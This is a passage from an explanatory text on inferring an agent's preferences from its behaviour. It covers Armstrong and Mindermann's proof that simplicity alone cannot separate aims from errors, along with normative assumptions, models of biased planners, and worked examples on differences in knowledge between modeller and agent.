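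Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) gave a formal proof of this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. Many pairs of reward function and planner produce exactly the same behaviour, and behaviour is all a modeller sees. In the small tree, for example, the modeller might see the agent take the risky act and then pick option Y over option X.

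| How the agent chooses | What it wants | What a helper should pick for it next time |
|---|---|---|
| Well, with some mistakes | X | X |
| Perfectly | Whatever it picks | Y |
| By fixed habit, whatever it wants | Nothing in particular | Either |
| As badly as possible | The opposite of whatever it picks | X |

Observing the agent in more situations, or even in every situation, would not rule out any of the last three explanations, because each can account for any behaviour.

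People usually reject such explanations as contrived, and a modeller might try to do the same by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this does not work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. A program that describes the true pair can also generate the agent's behaviour. A short, fixed addition then turns that behaviour into a perfect planner with matching rewards, a habitual planner with no rewards, or a planner that always does its worst. The false explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the true one, and may well be shorter, since a description of the true pair has to list the agent's real weaknesses separately from its aims.

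The proof shows that reasons for preferring one guess about an agent's aims must come from something other than its behaviour and a general preference for simplicity. It does not show that all guesses are equally good. The consequences can be serious, because two explanations that fit the behaviour equally well may imply opposite ways of helping the agent.

### Adding assumptions or other evidence

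Armstrong and Mindermann suggest adding "normative assumptions", which define what counts as a mistake. The puzzle-solving model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assumes that agents search towards what they want and fail because they stop too soon. This normative assumption rules out the agent that always does its worst.

Even easy cases don't settle the matter without such an assumption. A chess player who takes every checkmate in one move seems to want to win, but a player who wants to lose and always chooses as badly as possible would do the same. Giving the player more time doesn't settle it either. If longer thought leads to more wins, a modeller can say that thinking helps the player get what they want, or that the player wants to lose and thinking makes them worse at it. Nearly everyone would choose the first explanation, but that choice relies on the assumption that thinking tends to help.

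A modeller can also use specific facts about how people go wrong. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for false beliefs and for the inconsistency over time that Strotz described. In one of their examples, someone sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Someone else takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. A modeller who assumes perfect planning would conclude that the first person prefers doughnuts, and would struggle to explain the second person's detour. A model that includes naive and sophisticated planners can explain both routes with the same preferences, in which the café is better on reflection and the doughnuts are tempting up close.

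A modeller that knows what an agent wants in some tasks can learn what errors the agent makes there, then use that knowledge to infer what the agent wants in other tasks. For example, it could study how people play a game for money before inferring what they want in a task without a stated prize. This assumes that people make the same kinds of error in both. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the agent's way of planning with a neural network. The learned planner could lead to better inferences than a wrong assumption about the agent's bias, but the network planned less exactly than an ordinary algorithm, and this lost more accuracy than the learning gained.

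Other evidence includes what people say they want, how long they hesitate and whether they later express regret. For a computer program, a modeller can sometimes read the search log and see that the program considered the winning move but misjudged it. Such evidence can be strong, but the proof still partly applies. Speech is a kind of behaviour, and any set of statements could come from someone who always says the opposite of what they want. A modeller who relies on a person's regret assumes that people tend to regret mistakes rather than successes, which is a much weaker assumption than perfect planning.

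### When the modeller knows more, or less, than the agent

A modeller often knows something that the agent does not, such as that there is a second locked door or which moves are correct in a chess ending. The modeller then needs two sets of values, the agent's estimates to predict the choice and its own to work out what that choice will lead to.

Suppose an agent thinks that two options are worth 7 and 5, but the modeller knows that they are worth 2 and 8. Under logit choice with a precision of 1, the agent takes the first option 88 per cent of the time. It expects about 6.8 on average but gets about 2.7. A modeller who used the true values to predict the agent's choice, as well as to value the outcome, would predict that the agent almost always takes the second option and gets nearly 8 on average. The modeller's extra knowledge makes this prediction worse because the modeller wrongly assumes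 that the agent shares it.

A modeller may also know more about the agent's reliability than the agent does. A modeller with records of thousands of similar players can forecast a beginner's mistakes in a position the beginner has never seen. If the beginner does not expect those mistakes, the modeller again needs two separate forecasts.

In other respects the agent usually knows more than the modeller. It has seen its own cards, knows what it feels like eating tonight, and may search longer before its next move than the modeller can. A modeller who ignores this will take good choices for mistakes. For example, a weak chess player who sees a grandmaster give up a queen may think it a blunder because the win is still six moves away.

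The modeller can allow for this without finding the win. Suppose the modeller calculates a 10 per cent chance that the sacrifice is sound, and that a grandmaster would play such a move half the time if it were sound and one time in fifty if it were not. Once the grandmaster plays it, the chance that it is sound rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.018), or about 74 per cent. If a beginner would play it equally often in either case, seeing the beginner play it leaves the chance at 10 per cent.
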